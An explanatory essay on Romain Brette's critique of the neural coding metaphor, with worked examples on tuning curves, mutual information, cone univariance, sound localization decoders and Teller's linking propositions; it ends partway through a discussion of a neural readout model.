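# The critique of the neural coding metaphor: from correlation to claims about what the brain uses

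## What neuroscientists mean by a neural code

A neural code is a rule that relates stimuli, or other variables such as a movement or a position in space, to the activity of neurons. When neuroscientists find that a neuron's activity varies with some property of the world, they commonly say that the neuron "encodes" that property. The term comes from telecommunications and is now so common in neuroscience that people tend to forget it is a metaphor. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Romain Brette (2018) argued that the metaphor is often inappropriate and misleading. He argued that researchers measure a correlation and then draw conclusions about what the brain represents and acts on. The article drew 27 commentaries.

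### Spikes, rates and tuning curves

Most neurons in the vertebrate brain affect distant neurons through spikes, or action potentials. A spike is a reversal of the voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts about a millisecond. It travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A given neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, but their number and timing vary. For example, everything the brain receives from the eye arrives as spikes in the axons of retinal ganglion cells, about a million of which run through each human optic nerve.

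A firing rate is the number of spikes per unit of time. In 1926 the physiologists Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman recorded from single sensory fibres in a frog's muscle while they stretched the muscle with weights. The heavier the weight, the faster the fibre fired, and under a constant weight the rate gradually fell. The measured rate depends on the time window in which spikes are counted. Twelve spikes in 200 milliseconds make 60 spikes per second, but if ten of them fell in the first 50 milliseconds, the rate for that period alone would be 200 spikes per second. Brette uses the term "coding variable" for the measured quantity that supposedly carries the code, which here is the spike count in a fixed window. Other researchers have proposed different coding variables, such as the delay before the first spike and the degree to which several neurons fire together.

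The tuning curve is the most familiar way of displaying how a neuron responds. It plots the neuron's average response against one stimulus parameter, with the other parameters held fixed. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the primary visual cortex of monkeys in the 1960s, found many cells that fired briskly to a bar or edge at one orientation and hardly at all to a bar at right angles to it. To draw the tuning curve of such a cell, an experimenter might show a bar at twelve orientations, repeat each one twenty times, average the spike counts and plot the averages against the angle. The result is often a hump, which a formula of this kind fits well:

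f(θ) = b + a · exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²)

Here θ is the angle of the bar, θ₀ the orientation at which the cell fires most, σ the width of the curve, b the background response and a the height of the peak above it. The bar's contrast, length, speed and position on the screen stay constant. The averaging also hides a lot of variation between presentations. A cell that averages 20 spikes for a vertical bar may fire 15 on one presentation and 26 on the next.

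### Encoding, decoding and mutual information

For each stimulus s, an encoding model gives the probability of each response r, written p(r | s). Suppose a cell in visual cortex fires 20 spikes on average in response to a vertical bar and 5 in response to a horizontal one. Suppose also that the counts for each bar follow a Poisson distribution, a common first approximation for spike counts in which the variance equals the mean. Those two distributions are a complete encoding model for an experiment with these two bars.

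Decoding runs the other way, from the response to an estimate of the stimulus. Bayes' rule supplies the reversal:

p(s | r) = p(r | s) p(s) / p(r)

If the two bars appear equally often, the best guess is the bar under which the observed count is more probable. For a count of k spikes, the probability under "vertical" divided by the probability under "horizontal" comes to 4ᵏ · e⁻¹⁵, which passes 1 between k = 10 and k = 11. The experimenter should therefore guess "vertical" at 11 spikes or more and "horizontal" at 10 or fewer, and will be wrong on slightly more than one trial in a hundred. To do so well, the experimenter has to know both averages, and to know that there are only two bars and that they are equally frequent. (An ideal observer is a hypothetical decoder that makes the best possible use of the data and of knowledge of this sort.)

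A decoder in this sense is any procedure that estimates a variable from recorded activity, and the definition does not require the brain to contain one. In 2009, for example, Thomas Naselaris and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record activity in people's visual cortex as they looked at photographs, then reconstructed the photographs on a computer. They fitted encoding models that predicted the fMRI measurements from a picture, then combined those models with a large collection of natural images to find the picture that best accounted for a new set of measurements.

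Mutual information puts a number on how closely stimulus and response go together, without a commitment to any particular decoder. It is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(S;R) = Σ p(s,r) log₂ ( p(s,r) / (p(s) p(r)) )

The sum runs over all pairs of stimulus and response. In the simplest case, two bars are equally likely, and a cell always fires to the vertical one and never to the horizontal one. Only two pairs occur, "vertical, fires" and "horizontal, silent", each with probability ½. For each pair, the fraction inside the logarithm is ½ / (½ × ½) = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1. The total is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about which bar was shown. If the cell gives the wrong response on one trial in ten for each bar, the total drops to about 0.53 bits.

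This measure is symmetrical. The response carries as much information about the stimulus as the stimulus does about the response, so the measure does not show which causes the other. It also does not depend on which response goes with which stimulus. A cell that fired to horizontal bars and stayed silent for vertical ones would supply the same 1 bit, although any cell downstream of it would receive the opposite input. The measure does depend on how often each stimulus is shown. If the experimenter had shown the vertical bar on nine trials out of ten, even the faultless cell could have supplied no more than 0.47 bits, because there would have been less uncertainty to remove.

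### Where the vocabulary came from

Talk of messages in nerves is older than information theory. The philosopher Justin Garson, who considers the coding metaphor useful, traces its modern form to Adrian, who began writing about "messages", "signals" and "information" around 1926. Adrian could record single fibres because he had the vacuum-tube amplifier, which armies had used in the First World War to amplify and intercept coded messages. Garson thinks this wartime use influenced Adrian's choice of words. The words also suited the physiology, because the spikes in a fibre were all alike and a sensory message could vary only in the timing and number of its impulses. Adrian compared such a message to a succession of dots in Morse code.

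*A mathematical theory of communication*, published in 1948 by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, gave such talk a mathematical form and is the source of the measure described above. In Shannon's model, a source produces a message, a transmitter encodes it and sends it through a noisy channel, and a receiver decodes it for a destination. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. He could do this because engineers design both ends of a telephone or telegraph system, and the people who use it already know what their messages mean.

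The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow applied the theory to sensory physiology. In a 1961 chapter, *Possible principles underlying the transformations of sensory messages*, he proposed that sensory pathways recode their input to reduce its redundancy. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to be about equally bright, for example, so a retina that signalled every point separately would send mostly redundant information. Cells that respond to differences between neighbouring points would need fewer spikes for the same scene. Barlow's hypothesis shows the coding metaphor at its best, because it gave a quantitative and testable explanation of why retinal cells respond as they do.

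By 1968 Donald Perkel and Theodore Bullock had surveyed the field in *Neural coding*, their report on a work session of the Neurosciences Research Program. They catalogued the many features of spike trains that might serve as codes, and took coding to mean the representation and transformation of information in the nervous system. Representation is a stronger concept than anything in Shannon's formula, and Brette's critique begins from this difference.

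### Three senses of "code"

Brette compares Morse code with the retina to separate three things that people may mean by "code". The first is correspondence. In Morse, each letter corresponds to a sequence of dots and dashes (A is dot-dash, N is dash-dot), and a printed table captures all of it. The second is representation, which needs a reader. The receiving operator, who knows the table, takes dot-dash to stand for A. The third is causality, meaning that the message produces the signal and the signal affects its reader. The sending operator's hand closes a circuit, the current moves a sounder at the far end, and the receiving operator writes down a letter.

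The telegraph involves correspondence, causation and representation all at once, so the word "code" can cover all three without confusion. In the retina, visual scenes correspond to patterns of spikes in the ganglion cells, and an experimenter can tabulate this correspondence. Light in the eye causes the spikes, and the spikes have effects further on in the brain, but those effects may not depend on the particular quantity the experimenter tabulated. For the spikes to represent the scene, the brain has to interpret them as a receiving operator interprets a telegraph signal, but it doesn't have the experimenter's table.

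| Sense of "code" | In Morse telegraphy | In the retina |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Each letter has its own sequence of dots and dashes | Patterns of spikes vary with the visual scene |
| Representation | The sequence stands for the letter to an operator who knows the table | The spikes stand for the scene to the brain, if the brain can read them |
| Causality | The letter leads to the signal, and the signal leads the operator to write | Light leads to spikes, and the spikes affect later neurons |

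Brette argues that experiments on neural coding establish a code in the sense of correspondence, but that people draw conclusions from them that rely on representation, or at least on causality. Correspondence implies neither. He uses the term "semantic drift" for moving from "is sensitive to" to "represents" without new evidence.

Research on place cells shows how easily a correlation can turn into a claim about what the brain uses. These neurons, in the hippocampus of rats and other animals, fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. The experimenter measures a firing rate that varies with position and naturally reports that the cell encodes position. It is just as natural to call the hippocampus part of the brain's representation of space, which the rat uses to find its way. That last claim may well be true, but it needs support from other experiments, such as ones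 that disturb the cells' activity and look for a change in where the rat goes. The word "encodes" can make it seem that the recording has already provided that support.

The fMRI study illustrates how correspondence can exist on its own. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which correspond to the pictures closely enough for a computer to reconstruct what a person saw. Few people would conclude that the visual cortex uses blood oxygen to represent pictures to the rest of the brain. They regard the oxygen as a by-product of neural activity that happens to be informative to someone with a scanner. Spikes are much stronger candidates for representing pictures, because they act on other neurons. But a given measure of spikes, such as a count over half a second averaged across twenty trials, could still be like blood oxygen, informative to the experimenter but not used by the brain as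 a representation.

The claim that correspondence does not imply representation is modest, because correspondence could still be good evidence of representation. Brette wants a much stronger conclusion, that the coding metaphor "cannot provide a valid basis for theories of brain function", and he offers three further arguments for it. First, he argues that when neurons seem to encode an experimental parameter, the code depends on details of the experiment that the coding variable does not carry, so the code can represent less than people suppose. Second, he argues that codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known, whereas a perceiving animal has to build its knowledge from the relations between its sensory signals and its own actions. Third, he argues that coding variables are observations tied to the timing of an experiment, while spikes are events that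 act at particular moments within a system full of loops. The first argument criticizes how researchers interpret their data, and better experiments might meet it. The other two, if they are right, count against the metaphor however carefully anyone uses it.

### The exchange

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* publishes long "target articles" with short commentaries by other researchers and a response from the author. Brette's target article went online on 16 July 2018, and the journal published it in volume 42, in 2019, with 27 commentaries and his response. The commentators included neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Some went further than Brette, such as Bjorn Merker in *Codes are for messages, not for neurons*. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle criticised Brette's analysis of the concept of coding.

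In *Neural coding*, his response to commentators, Brette (2019) reported that most of them accepted that researchers often misuse the metaphor, but they disagreed about whether the metaphor itself is at fault or only careless use of it. This is Brette's own summary of his critics, so it deserves some caution, but the division is real. If only careless use is at fault, neuroscientists can keep speaking of codes as long as they state which sense they mean and give evidence for it. Brette holds that the metaphor itself is at fault because it brings with it what he calls a bureaucratic model of the brain, in which agents pass formally encoded information along a chain of command.

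## What a tuning curve shows and what it leaves open

A tuning curve comes from an experiment in which only one property of the stimulus varies. Saying that the neuron therefore encodes that property suggests that the property's value can be worked out from the neuron's response. This is often possible in the experiment, but in ordinary surroundings, where many things vary at once, the same response may fit almost any value.

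### The overwise neuron

Francis Crick described a mistake of this sort in his 1979 *Scientific American* article *Thinking about the brain*. He called it the fallacy of the overwise neuron, which is to credit a neuron with conveying more than its output could convey to the cells that receive it.

Suppose that a cell in visual cortex has no background activity and fires an average of 40 spikes to a vertical bar at high contrast, but only 10 to the same bar at low contrast. Its tuning curve for orientation follows the bell-shaped formula from the previous section, with a width σ of 20° at both contrasts. Ten spikes could then come from a low-contrast vertical bar or from a high-contrast bar tilted by 33°. The experimenter can tell these apart because they set the contrast, but a cell that received only these spikes could not.

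Brette's target article traces the mistake to the way experimenters build tuning curves. An experimenter picks a value of some parameter θ, say 30°, and a program turns this number into a stimulus, say a white bar of a certain length and brightness on a grey screen. The stimulus then acts on the animal, and the neuron responds. If S is the rule that turns the parameter into a stimulus, and g the process that turns the stimulus into a response, then

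r = g(S(θ))

The tuning curve therefore describes S and g together. But only g is a property of the animal, because the experimenter chose S. To recover θ from r, one has to know S, that is, that the screen shows a single bar and how long and bright the bar is. If the experimenter replaces the bars with striped gratings, S changes, and the curve may change too, even though the neuron is the same.

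In his response to commentators, Brette describes the relation behind such a code as one of command, because the experimenter imposes a known stimulus on the animal. He accepts that "the neuron encodes the stimulus" can be a literal report of what he calls a contextual correlation, one that holds under the conditions of the experiment. The problem arises when people drop those conditions and talk as if the brain had access to the correlation.

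### A cone's response to wavelength

Cones, the light receptors that colour vision depends on, make the problem simple enough to calculate. Each type of cone absorbs some wavelengths better than others. In a simplified model without noise, a cone's response equals the light's intensity multiplied by the cone's sensitivity to the light's wavelength. The light has one of two equally likely wavelengths, and the cone's sensitivity is 0.5 to the shorter and 1 to the longer.

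| Wavelength | Response at intensity 1 | Response at intensity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter (sensitivity 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Longer (sensitivity 1) | 1 | 2 |

If the experimenter keeps the intensity at 1, the response is 0.5 for the shorter wavelength and 1 for the longer. Each response corresponds to one wavelength, so the response carries 1 bit of information about wavelength.

Now suppose the intensity is 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the wavelength. A response of 0.5 can only come from the shorter wavelength, and a response of 2 only from the longer, but a response of 1 could come from either. A response of 1 occurs half the time and leaves the full bit of uncertainty, while the other responses leave none. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore half a bit, so the response carries 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bit about wavelength.

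More variation in intensity reduces the information further. If the intensity can take n equally likely values, each double the one before, only the weakest and strongest responses are unambiguous, and the response carries 1/n bits of information about the wavelength. For ten intensities, from 1 to 512, that is a tenth of a bit. The tuning curve does not show this loss. Averaged over all ten intensities, the cone still responds twice as strongly to the longer wavelength, just as it did when the intensity was fixed.

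The experimenter could also have held the wavelength constant and varied the intensity between 1 and 2. The same cone would then have supplied 1 bit about intensity, and the experimenter would have reported that it encodes intensity. Physiologists have long known this feature of photoreceptors as the principle of univariance, William Rushton's term. A receptor responds the same way to every photon it absorbs, whatever the wavelength, so wavelength affects only how likely the receptor is to absorb a photon.

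A second type of cone, with a sensitivity of 1 to the shorter wavelength and 0.5 to the longer, solves the problem in this example. At intensity I, the shorter wavelength produces responses of 0.5I and I in the first and second cones, and the longer produces I and 0.5I. The ratio of the first cone's response to the second's is therefore 0.5 for the shorter wavelength and 2 for the longer, at any intensity. Together, the two cones supply the full bit of information about wavelength, although each alone supplies half a bit when there are two intensities. Cells further on in the retina compare the responses of different cone types by taking differences rather than ratios.

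### A neuron with a flat tuning curve

A neuron can also have no tuning to a property and still be necessary for recovering it. Brette gives an example in a note to his target article. One neuron's response is A = X + Z, where X is the property and Z is unrelated to it, and another's is B = Z. B is uncorrelated with X, so the second neuron's tuning curve for X is flat. But A − B = X, so the two responses together recover the property exactly.

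If X and Z are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, the results are similar to those for the cones. A is 0 in a quarter of cases, so X must be 0, and 2 in another quarter, so X must be 1. In the remaining half, A is 1 and X could be either. A therefore carries 0.5 bit about X and B carries none, but together they carry 1 bit. Statisticians call a variable like B a suppressor because it improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another variable.

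Eye movements provide a natural example. The position of an object's image on the retina depends on the object's direction from the head minus the direction of the eyes. If an animal moves its eyes independently of the object, a neuron that fires according to eye position will have a flat tuning curve for the object's direction. An experimenter looking for cells that encode object direction would exclude this neuron, even though that direction can't be computed without adding eye position to retinal position.

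When experimenters record from many neurons, plot each one's tuning and keep only the cells with a clear peak, they will include cells whose responses are badly ambiguous outside the experiment and leave out cells that could resolve the ambiguity.

### Locating a sound

Hearing researchers have disputed these points. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left, and this gap, called the interaural time difference (ITD), grows as the source moves to the side. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) gives a human maximum of roughly 500 microseconds, about half the duration of a spike. Brette's example is a neuron that Tom Yin and Joseph Chan recorded in 1990 in the medial superior olive of a cat, a brainstem structure where signals from the two ears meet. The neuron's firing rate rises and falls with the ITD, so it has a tuning curve for ITD. Since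 ITD depends on direction, one might say that the cell encodes where a sound comes from.

Some neurons of this sort are very sensitive. In *The ability of inferior colliculus neurons to signal differences in interaural delay* (2001), Skottun, Shackleton and colleagues studied 53 cells in the guinea pig inferior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives output from the olive. They worked out the smallest change in ITD that an ideal observer could detect from one cell's spike counts. They compared the distributions of counts at two ITDs and calculated how often an observer given one count from each could tell which was which. Thresholds ranged from several hundred microseconds down to 20 or 30, while the best human thresholds are 10 to 20 microseconds. In *Interaural Time Difference Discrimination Thresholds for Single Neurons in the Inferior Colliculus* (2003), Shackleton, Skottun and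 colleagues played 50-millisecond tones to anaesthetized guinea pigs, a hundred times at each ITD, and again found best thresholds of about 30 microseconds. They concluded that human performance can be explained without pooling many neurons.

At the time, nobody had measured guinea pigs' behavioural thresholds. *Interactions of Interaural Time and Level Differences in Spatial Hearing* (2025) lists later measurements of 23 to 45 microseconds for guinea pigs and 6.9 to 28 microseconds for humans. The best neurons therefore match the performance of both species, and the claim about single neurons has held up well on its own terms.

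The experimenters played the same tone repeatedly and changed only its ITD, so any change in the spike count beyond noise had to come from the ITD. Changing the tone's pitch or loudness might also have changed the count. A listener can point to a voice, a snapping twig or a passing car without knowing in advance what the sound will be. A threshold measured with one tone shows how finely a cell's response varies with ITD, but not whether the response could indicate location when the sound is unfamiliar.

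The same emphasis on sensitivity lies behind a theory that researchers call slope coding. Stecker, Harrington and Middlebrooks (2005), in *Location Coding by Opponent Neural Populations in the Auditory Cortex*, found that most neurons in a cat's auditory cortex respond most strongly to sounds far to one side. Few have their peak straight ahead, even though people and animals discriminate directions best there. The puzzle goes away if what matters for discrimination is the slope of the tuning curve. For a small change δ in location x, the change in a cell's average response f is about f′(x)·δ, so the cell discriminates well where

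|f′(x)| · δ / u

is large, u being the standard deviation of its response. At the peak of the curve the slope is zero, and a small shift makes almost no difference. Cells that prefer the far left or far right have their steepest slopes near the middle. Stecker and colleagues explored the idea that the difference in activity between a left-preferring and a right-preferring population represents the location of a sound. A similar theory for the brainstem adds up the activity on each side of the brain and compares the two sums.

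### What happens when the sounds vary

Goodman, Benichoux and Brette (2013), in *Decoding neural responses to temporal cues for sound localization*, tested whether the comparison between the two sides would still work with varied sounds. Recording the responses they needed, from up to 480 cells to 11 hours of sound each, would have taken more than seven months of continuous recording, so they simulated the cells. Each model cell filters the sound at the two ears around a preferred frequency, delays one signal relative to the other and fires more when the two signals then match. The ITD at which it fires most is its best delay. Goodman and colleagues drew the best delays from distributions based on recordings in guinea pigs and cats.

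They then estimated the ITD from the simulated spikes in several ways. The hemispheric decoder adds up the spikes on each side, computes (L − R)/(L + R) and looks up the ITD that usually goes with this value. The pattern decoder stores each cell's average response to every ITD, then selects the ITD whose stored pattern across cells best resembles the current one. The smoothed-peak decoder smooths the spike counts across cells with similar best delays and outputs the delay with the highest count.

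When Goodman and colleagues calibrated and tested the decoders on noise from a single narrow frequency band, the hemispheric decoder did nearly as well as the pattern decoder for the guinea pig up to about 1 kHz. This agrees with earlier studies in which simple summing lost nothing, since those studies also varied little besides the ITD. With white noise, which contains all frequencies, the pattern decoder's error was about half the hemispheric decoder's for the guinea pig, and the gap was wider for the cat. When the decoders were calibrated on white noise and tested on narrow bands, all of them did much worse, and the hemispheric decoder was the least accurate above 700 Hz for the guinea pig and 500 Hz for the cat.

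The reason is that the hemispheric difference depends on a product, just as the cone's response depends on intensity multiplied by sensitivity. Here the product is the ITD multiplied by the frequency, which gives how far one ear's signal is ahead of the other's as a fraction of a cycle. An ITD of 200 microseconds at 1,000 Hz is a fifth of a cycle, and so is an ITD of 400 microseconds at 500 Hz, so the product alone isn't enough to work out the ITD. At about 1,300 Hz, the hemispheric difference is ambiguous even for a single frequency, because a value of −0.8 fits both 100 and 300 microseconds. Sounds with more energy at low frequencies also pulled the hemispheric estimate towards the middle, so an animal that relied on it would place a rumble closer to straight ahead than a hiss from the same spot.

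Goodman and colleagues also used measurements of how real heads alter sound on its way to each ear, and compared the resulting errors, in degrees, with those of animals and people.

| Listener | Average error of the hemispheric decoder | Average error in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5° | 2–4° |
| Human | about 10° at best | about 5° |
| Barn owl | more than 30° | less than about 10° |

The small gap for the cat rests on an optimistic figure for the hemispheric decoder, 5°, because the simulation used one kind of noise, in quiet, at ear level, whereas the real cats also had to judge height. The pattern decoder's error for the cat was close to zero, better than any cat's, because the simulated task was so easy. For humans, nobody knows the distribution of best delays, so Goodman and colleagues tried three plausible ones, and the hemispheric decoder did badly with all of them. The owl's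 result is the most dramatic but counts for less, because owls use frequencies of about 2 to 8 kHz, at which the hemispheric difference is bound to be ambiguous, and because the theory was proposed for mammals. For the guinea pig, the behavioural data available at the time were not enough to choose between the decoders.

Lesion and recording studies support the same conclusion. Cats and people who have lost the inferior colliculus on one side locate sounds poorly on the opposite side but almost normally on the same side, which is hard to explain if locating a sound requires comparing the two hemispheres. In *Neurons in primary auditory cortex represent sound source location*, Wood, Town and Bizley (2019) recorded from ferrets as they judged where sounds came from, and found that decoders using the pattern of activity outperformed decoders using two summed channels.

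Goodman and colleagues used the pattern decoder to estimate how much information the varied tuning of the cells makes available. They did not claim that the brain matches stored patterns, and neither finding shows that it does. Their simulations show that a decoder can look excellent when only one property varies and fail when others vary too. An experimenter who compares theories of the neural code with a single repeated stimulus may therefore pick the wrong theory.

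Wood and colleagues also report evidence that limits the critique. When they varied which location cues the sounds contained, some cortical neurons kept the same spatial tuning. The claim that those neurons encode location therefore rests on tuning measured under more than one set of conditions. The experiment does not cover every condition, but it shows that context dependence can be measured and that it varies between neurons.

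### Encoding the context as well

The obvious solution is to suppose that the brain encodes the context too. If a neuron's response depends on both orientation and contrast, other neurons could supply the contrast, and the responses of the whole group would then determine both. The second cone and neuron B show that this can work. It works whenever each combination of property and context produces a different set of responses across the group.

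Goodman and colleagues tried a repair of this kind on the hemispheric decoder. To correct for the difference growing with frequency, they divided each cell's contribution by the cell's preferred frequency. The errors went down but were still larger than when the decoder handled a single frequency band. A similar correction improved the pattern decoder, which above 600 Hz performed almost as well as it did in a single band.

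Averaging over many neurons reduces noise. If the noise in each of N neurons is independent, averaging divides its standard deviation by √N, so a hundred neurons cut it to a tenth. But averaging doesn't remove changes that affect all the neurons together, such as those produced by a different kind of sound. To remove those, the brain would have to compare neurons with different tuning, as in A − B. Goodman and colleagues checked this by changing how widely the best delays were spread. When the cells were all much alike, the pattern decoder had little advantage. As the spread increased towards its natural value, the pattern decoder improved and the hemispheric decoder hardly changed. Variety among the neurons made the estimates robust. Goodman and Brette (2010), in *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization*, had earlier built a model on the same principle, in which the pattern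 of synchrony across neurons depends on the location of a source rather than on the sound it makes.

A population of neurons can therefore resolve the ambiguity in a single neuron's response, provided that the things that vary form a known list. Brette replies in the target article that context is not such a list, because the context defines the variables. For example, the two cones can recover the wavelength of a light that has only one. If both wavelengths shine at once, each at intensity 1, both cones respond with 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A single intermediate wavelength to which both cones have a sensitivity of 0.75 would produce the same responses at intensity 2. No calculation on the two responses can recover "the wavelength" of the mixture, because the mixture doesn't have one. Similarly, a bar on a screen has an orientation, but a bush has no single orientation, and the direction of "the source"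 assumes that there is one source. An experimenter who adds contrast or loudness to the list of encoded variables still assumes that the scene has those variables.

Place cells raise a similar difficulty. In 1987 Robert Muller and John Kubie recorded from the same hippocampal cells while rats explored enclosures of different shapes. Many cells that fired in a particular spot in one enclosure did not fire in another, or fired in a spot with no obvious relation to the first. This change, called remapping, alters which place goes with which cell, whereas contrast often changes only the height of a visual neuron's tuning curve. If the experimenter treated the enclosure as a further variable, each new enclosure would need a new table matching cells to places, and the old tables would not help predict it.

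This is a good objection to the unqualified claim that a neuron, or a population, encodes X. As a general objection to codes it is too demanding, because perception itself goes wrong in unusual scenes. Most people see a suitable mixture of red and green light as yellow, and can't distinguish it from light of a single intermediate wavelength. Two loudspeakers that play the same signal create the impression of one source between them, which is how stereo recordings work. A code in a theory of perception therefore has to work wherever the animal succeeds, but not in every context, and ideally it should fail where the animal fails. Most tuning experiments cover a far smaller range of contexts than those in which the animal succeeds, so Brette's complaint about the evidence stands even if one rejects his stronger conclusion about codes.

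### Lehky and Sereno's intrinsic codes

In their commentary, Sidney Lehky and Anne Sereno accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that there is a problem with what they call extrinsic codes, which are defined by reference to something outside the brain. Tuning curves are extrinsic because interpreting a response requires knowing which orientation or location each neuron prefers. Lehky and Sereno propose an alternative they call intrinsic coding, which treats the responses of a whole population as a single vector, with one number for each neuron, and looks at how the vectors for different stimuli relate to one another.

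For instance, suppose two neurons respond to objects at three positions with spike counts of (2, 10), (5, 6) and (8, 2). The distance between the first and second vectors is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The second and third are also 5 apart, and the first and third are 10 apart. So the three vectors lie in a row with the second in the middle, and if distances between responses reflect distances in space, so do the three positions. One can work this out without knowing which position each neuron responds to most, although the distances don't show which end is left. Sereno and Lehky (2011) applied a statistical version of this method, multidimensional scaling, to recordings from monkeys. Responses in a parietal area reproduced the layout of the stimulus positions quite accurately, and responses in a temporal area gave a more distorted layout.

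Brette answers that a population response has the same problem as a single neuron's response, because a vector is no more structured than a single number. Only the observer notices the distances between vectors: "the responses do not represent the relation, they only instantiate it." The three vectors in the example come from different moments. The experimenter has all of them in a file and can measure the distances between them, but at any moment the brain has only the current one.

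Brette is right that having a relation is different from representing it. Three trees can stand in a row without representing a line. But the distances between responses may matter to the brain even if nothing in the brain measures them. Take a cell that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of a synapse. If w is the vector of synaptic strengths, the cell's output for a population response r is w·r, and for any two responses

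|w·r₁ − w·r₂| ≤ |w| · |r₁ − r₂|

Population responses that are close together must therefore produce similar outputs in this cell, unless its synapses are very strong. An animal that had learned to reach for an object at one position would tend to make a similar movement when the object was slightly to one side, without storing a table of preferred locations. This gives Lehky and Sereno's distances a possible role that the experimenter's labels lack. Whether they play that role in a real brain depends on the synapses of the receiving cells, and a recording of the population alone gives no information about those synapses.

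## Who does the decoding?

Researchers calculated the thresholds and error rates for locating sounds from real or simulated spike counts. An animal has no access to those calculations, but it has other neurons that receive the spikes and respond to them. Going from "an experimenter can decode X" to "the brain decodes X" therefore requires a reason to think that those neurons do what the experimenter did, or something with the same result.

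### What an ideal observer has to know

In a task like the one used to determine the guinea pig thresholds, an ideal observer has to decide from one neuron's spikes which of two successive sounds with different ITDs was further to the right. Brette points out in his target article how much this involves.

| What the observer does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Counts the spikes that follow each sound | The time at which each response starts and ends |
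| Keeps the first count until the second is complete | A memory that the second response does not disturb |
| Ignores all other neurons | Knowledge of which neuron the experimenter chose |
| Compares the two counts | Assurance that only the ITD has changed |
| Picks a sound | Knowledge of whether this neuron fires more or less as a sound moves right |

The choice of time window alone noticeably affects how well an observer can tell two sounds apart from a cell's spikes. Suppose a cell fires an average of 10 spikes during one 200-millisecond sound and 16 during the other, with Poisson variation, and 10 spikes per second in silence. An observer who counts spikes only during the sounds will tell which was which about 88% of the time. One who counts for a full second from the start of each sound will include an average of 8 irrelevant spikes per count and be right about 82% of the time. An observer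 who doesn't know when the sounds occurred won't know which spikes to count.

The last row of the table also matters because the count rises on one side of the tuning curve's peak and falls on the other as the sound moves right, so the same difference in counts can require opposite answers.

The experimenter knows all this because they chose the neuron, started the sounds and played each one many times. An animal that hears a twig snap gets one sound rather than a pair, no warning that a trial has begun, and spikes from thousands of neurons at once.

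The ideal observer is still useful because it sets an upper limit on performance. If an ideal observer with access to every spike in the auditory nerves could not tell two sounds apart, the animal could not do so by ear either, because later stages can't restore information that earlier ones have lost. Researchers also compare people with ideal observers to allow for the difficulty of a task. But an ideal observer's success does not show that the animal decodes the same way.

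### Teller's linking propositions

That conclusion needs an extra assumption, of a kind that the vision scientist Davida Teller described in *Linking propositions* (1984, reprinted in Noe and Thompson's *Vision and Mind*, 2002). A linking proposition is a claim that a particular mapping holds between physiological states and perceptual states. Its specific form is that people perceive X whenever neurons Y are in states Z. Teller wrote about perception, but the same kind of assumption connects neurons to behaviour. When someone uses the ideal observer to explain hearing, it becomes a linking proposition, roughly that a listener judges the second sound to be further right whenever this neuron fires more spikes to it than to the first.

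Teller sorted the more general linking propositions into families, and the family she called Identity shows exactly where the inference goes wrong. One of its members is that if people can tell two sensations apart, the underlying physiological states must differ. She thought this about as secure as such principles get. Another member runs the other way, from a difference in physiological states to a difference in sensations. Teller held that this is not true in general, because later stages of processing may lose the difference. (Because neural responses vary from trial to trial, she took "differ" to mean that the responses are statistically distinguishable over many trials, which is what an ideal observer measures.)

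In colour vision, some of the information that neurons carry doesn't reach perception. When red and green lights of equal brightness alternate quickly enough, people see one steady colour. Moshe Gur and Max Snodderly reported in 1997 that colour-sensitive cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys still follow the alternation at these speeds. An ideal observer of those cells' responses could easily detect a flicker that people can't see.

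The close match between the best single-neuron thresholds and listeners' thresholds adds some support, but inferring an explanation from it relies on another proposition in Teller's catalogue, Analogy, which assumes that if physiological data look like perceptual data when plotted on comparable axes, the physiology explains the perception. Vision scientists constantly make this assumption, sometimes with good reason. The absorption spectrum of rhodopsin, the pigment in the eye's rods, largely explains how sensitivity to dim light varies with wavelength, but many other facts also support that explanation. A match between two thresholds is much less specific evidence, because many combinations of better and worse neurons could yield the same threshold.

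Teller also used the term "bridge locus" for the neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of perception. Linking perception to neurons at an earlier stage requires assumptions about every stage in between. The inferior colliculus, where Skottun and colleagues recorded, is far from any likely bridge locus for hearing. In vision, the stages are too interconnected to form a single chain. Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, noted that at least two thirds of the possible connections between visual areas of the cortex exist. He concluded that the concept, though not false, has become too complex and amorphous for Teller's purpose. If he is right, the brain may have no single place where decoding finishes.

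### A readout that neurons could perform

The inference would be stronger if neurons had a plausible way to do the observer's decoding. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006), in *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, proposed one. In their model, a layer of output neurons receives spikes from a population of sensory neurons. Each output neuron corresponds to one possible stimulus θ, and its activity measures the likelihood of θ, which is the probability of the observed spikes if θ were the stimulus.

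Let fᵢ(θ) be the tuning curve of sensory neuron i. If its counts follow a Poisson distribution, the logarithm of the probability that it fires nᵢ spikes is

nᵢ log fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θ) − log(nᵢ!)

If the neurons vary independently, the logarithms for all of them simply add up. The last term doesn't depend on the stimulus, so it makes no difference to which stimulus comes out ahead. The middle term, added up over all the neurons, makes no difference either, provided that the mean counts have the same total for every stimulus. That leaves

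log L(θ) = Σ nᵢ log fᵢ(θ)

Each output neuron only has to add up its inputs with fixed synaptic weights, each equal to the logarithm of the corresponding sensory neuron's tuning curve at θ.

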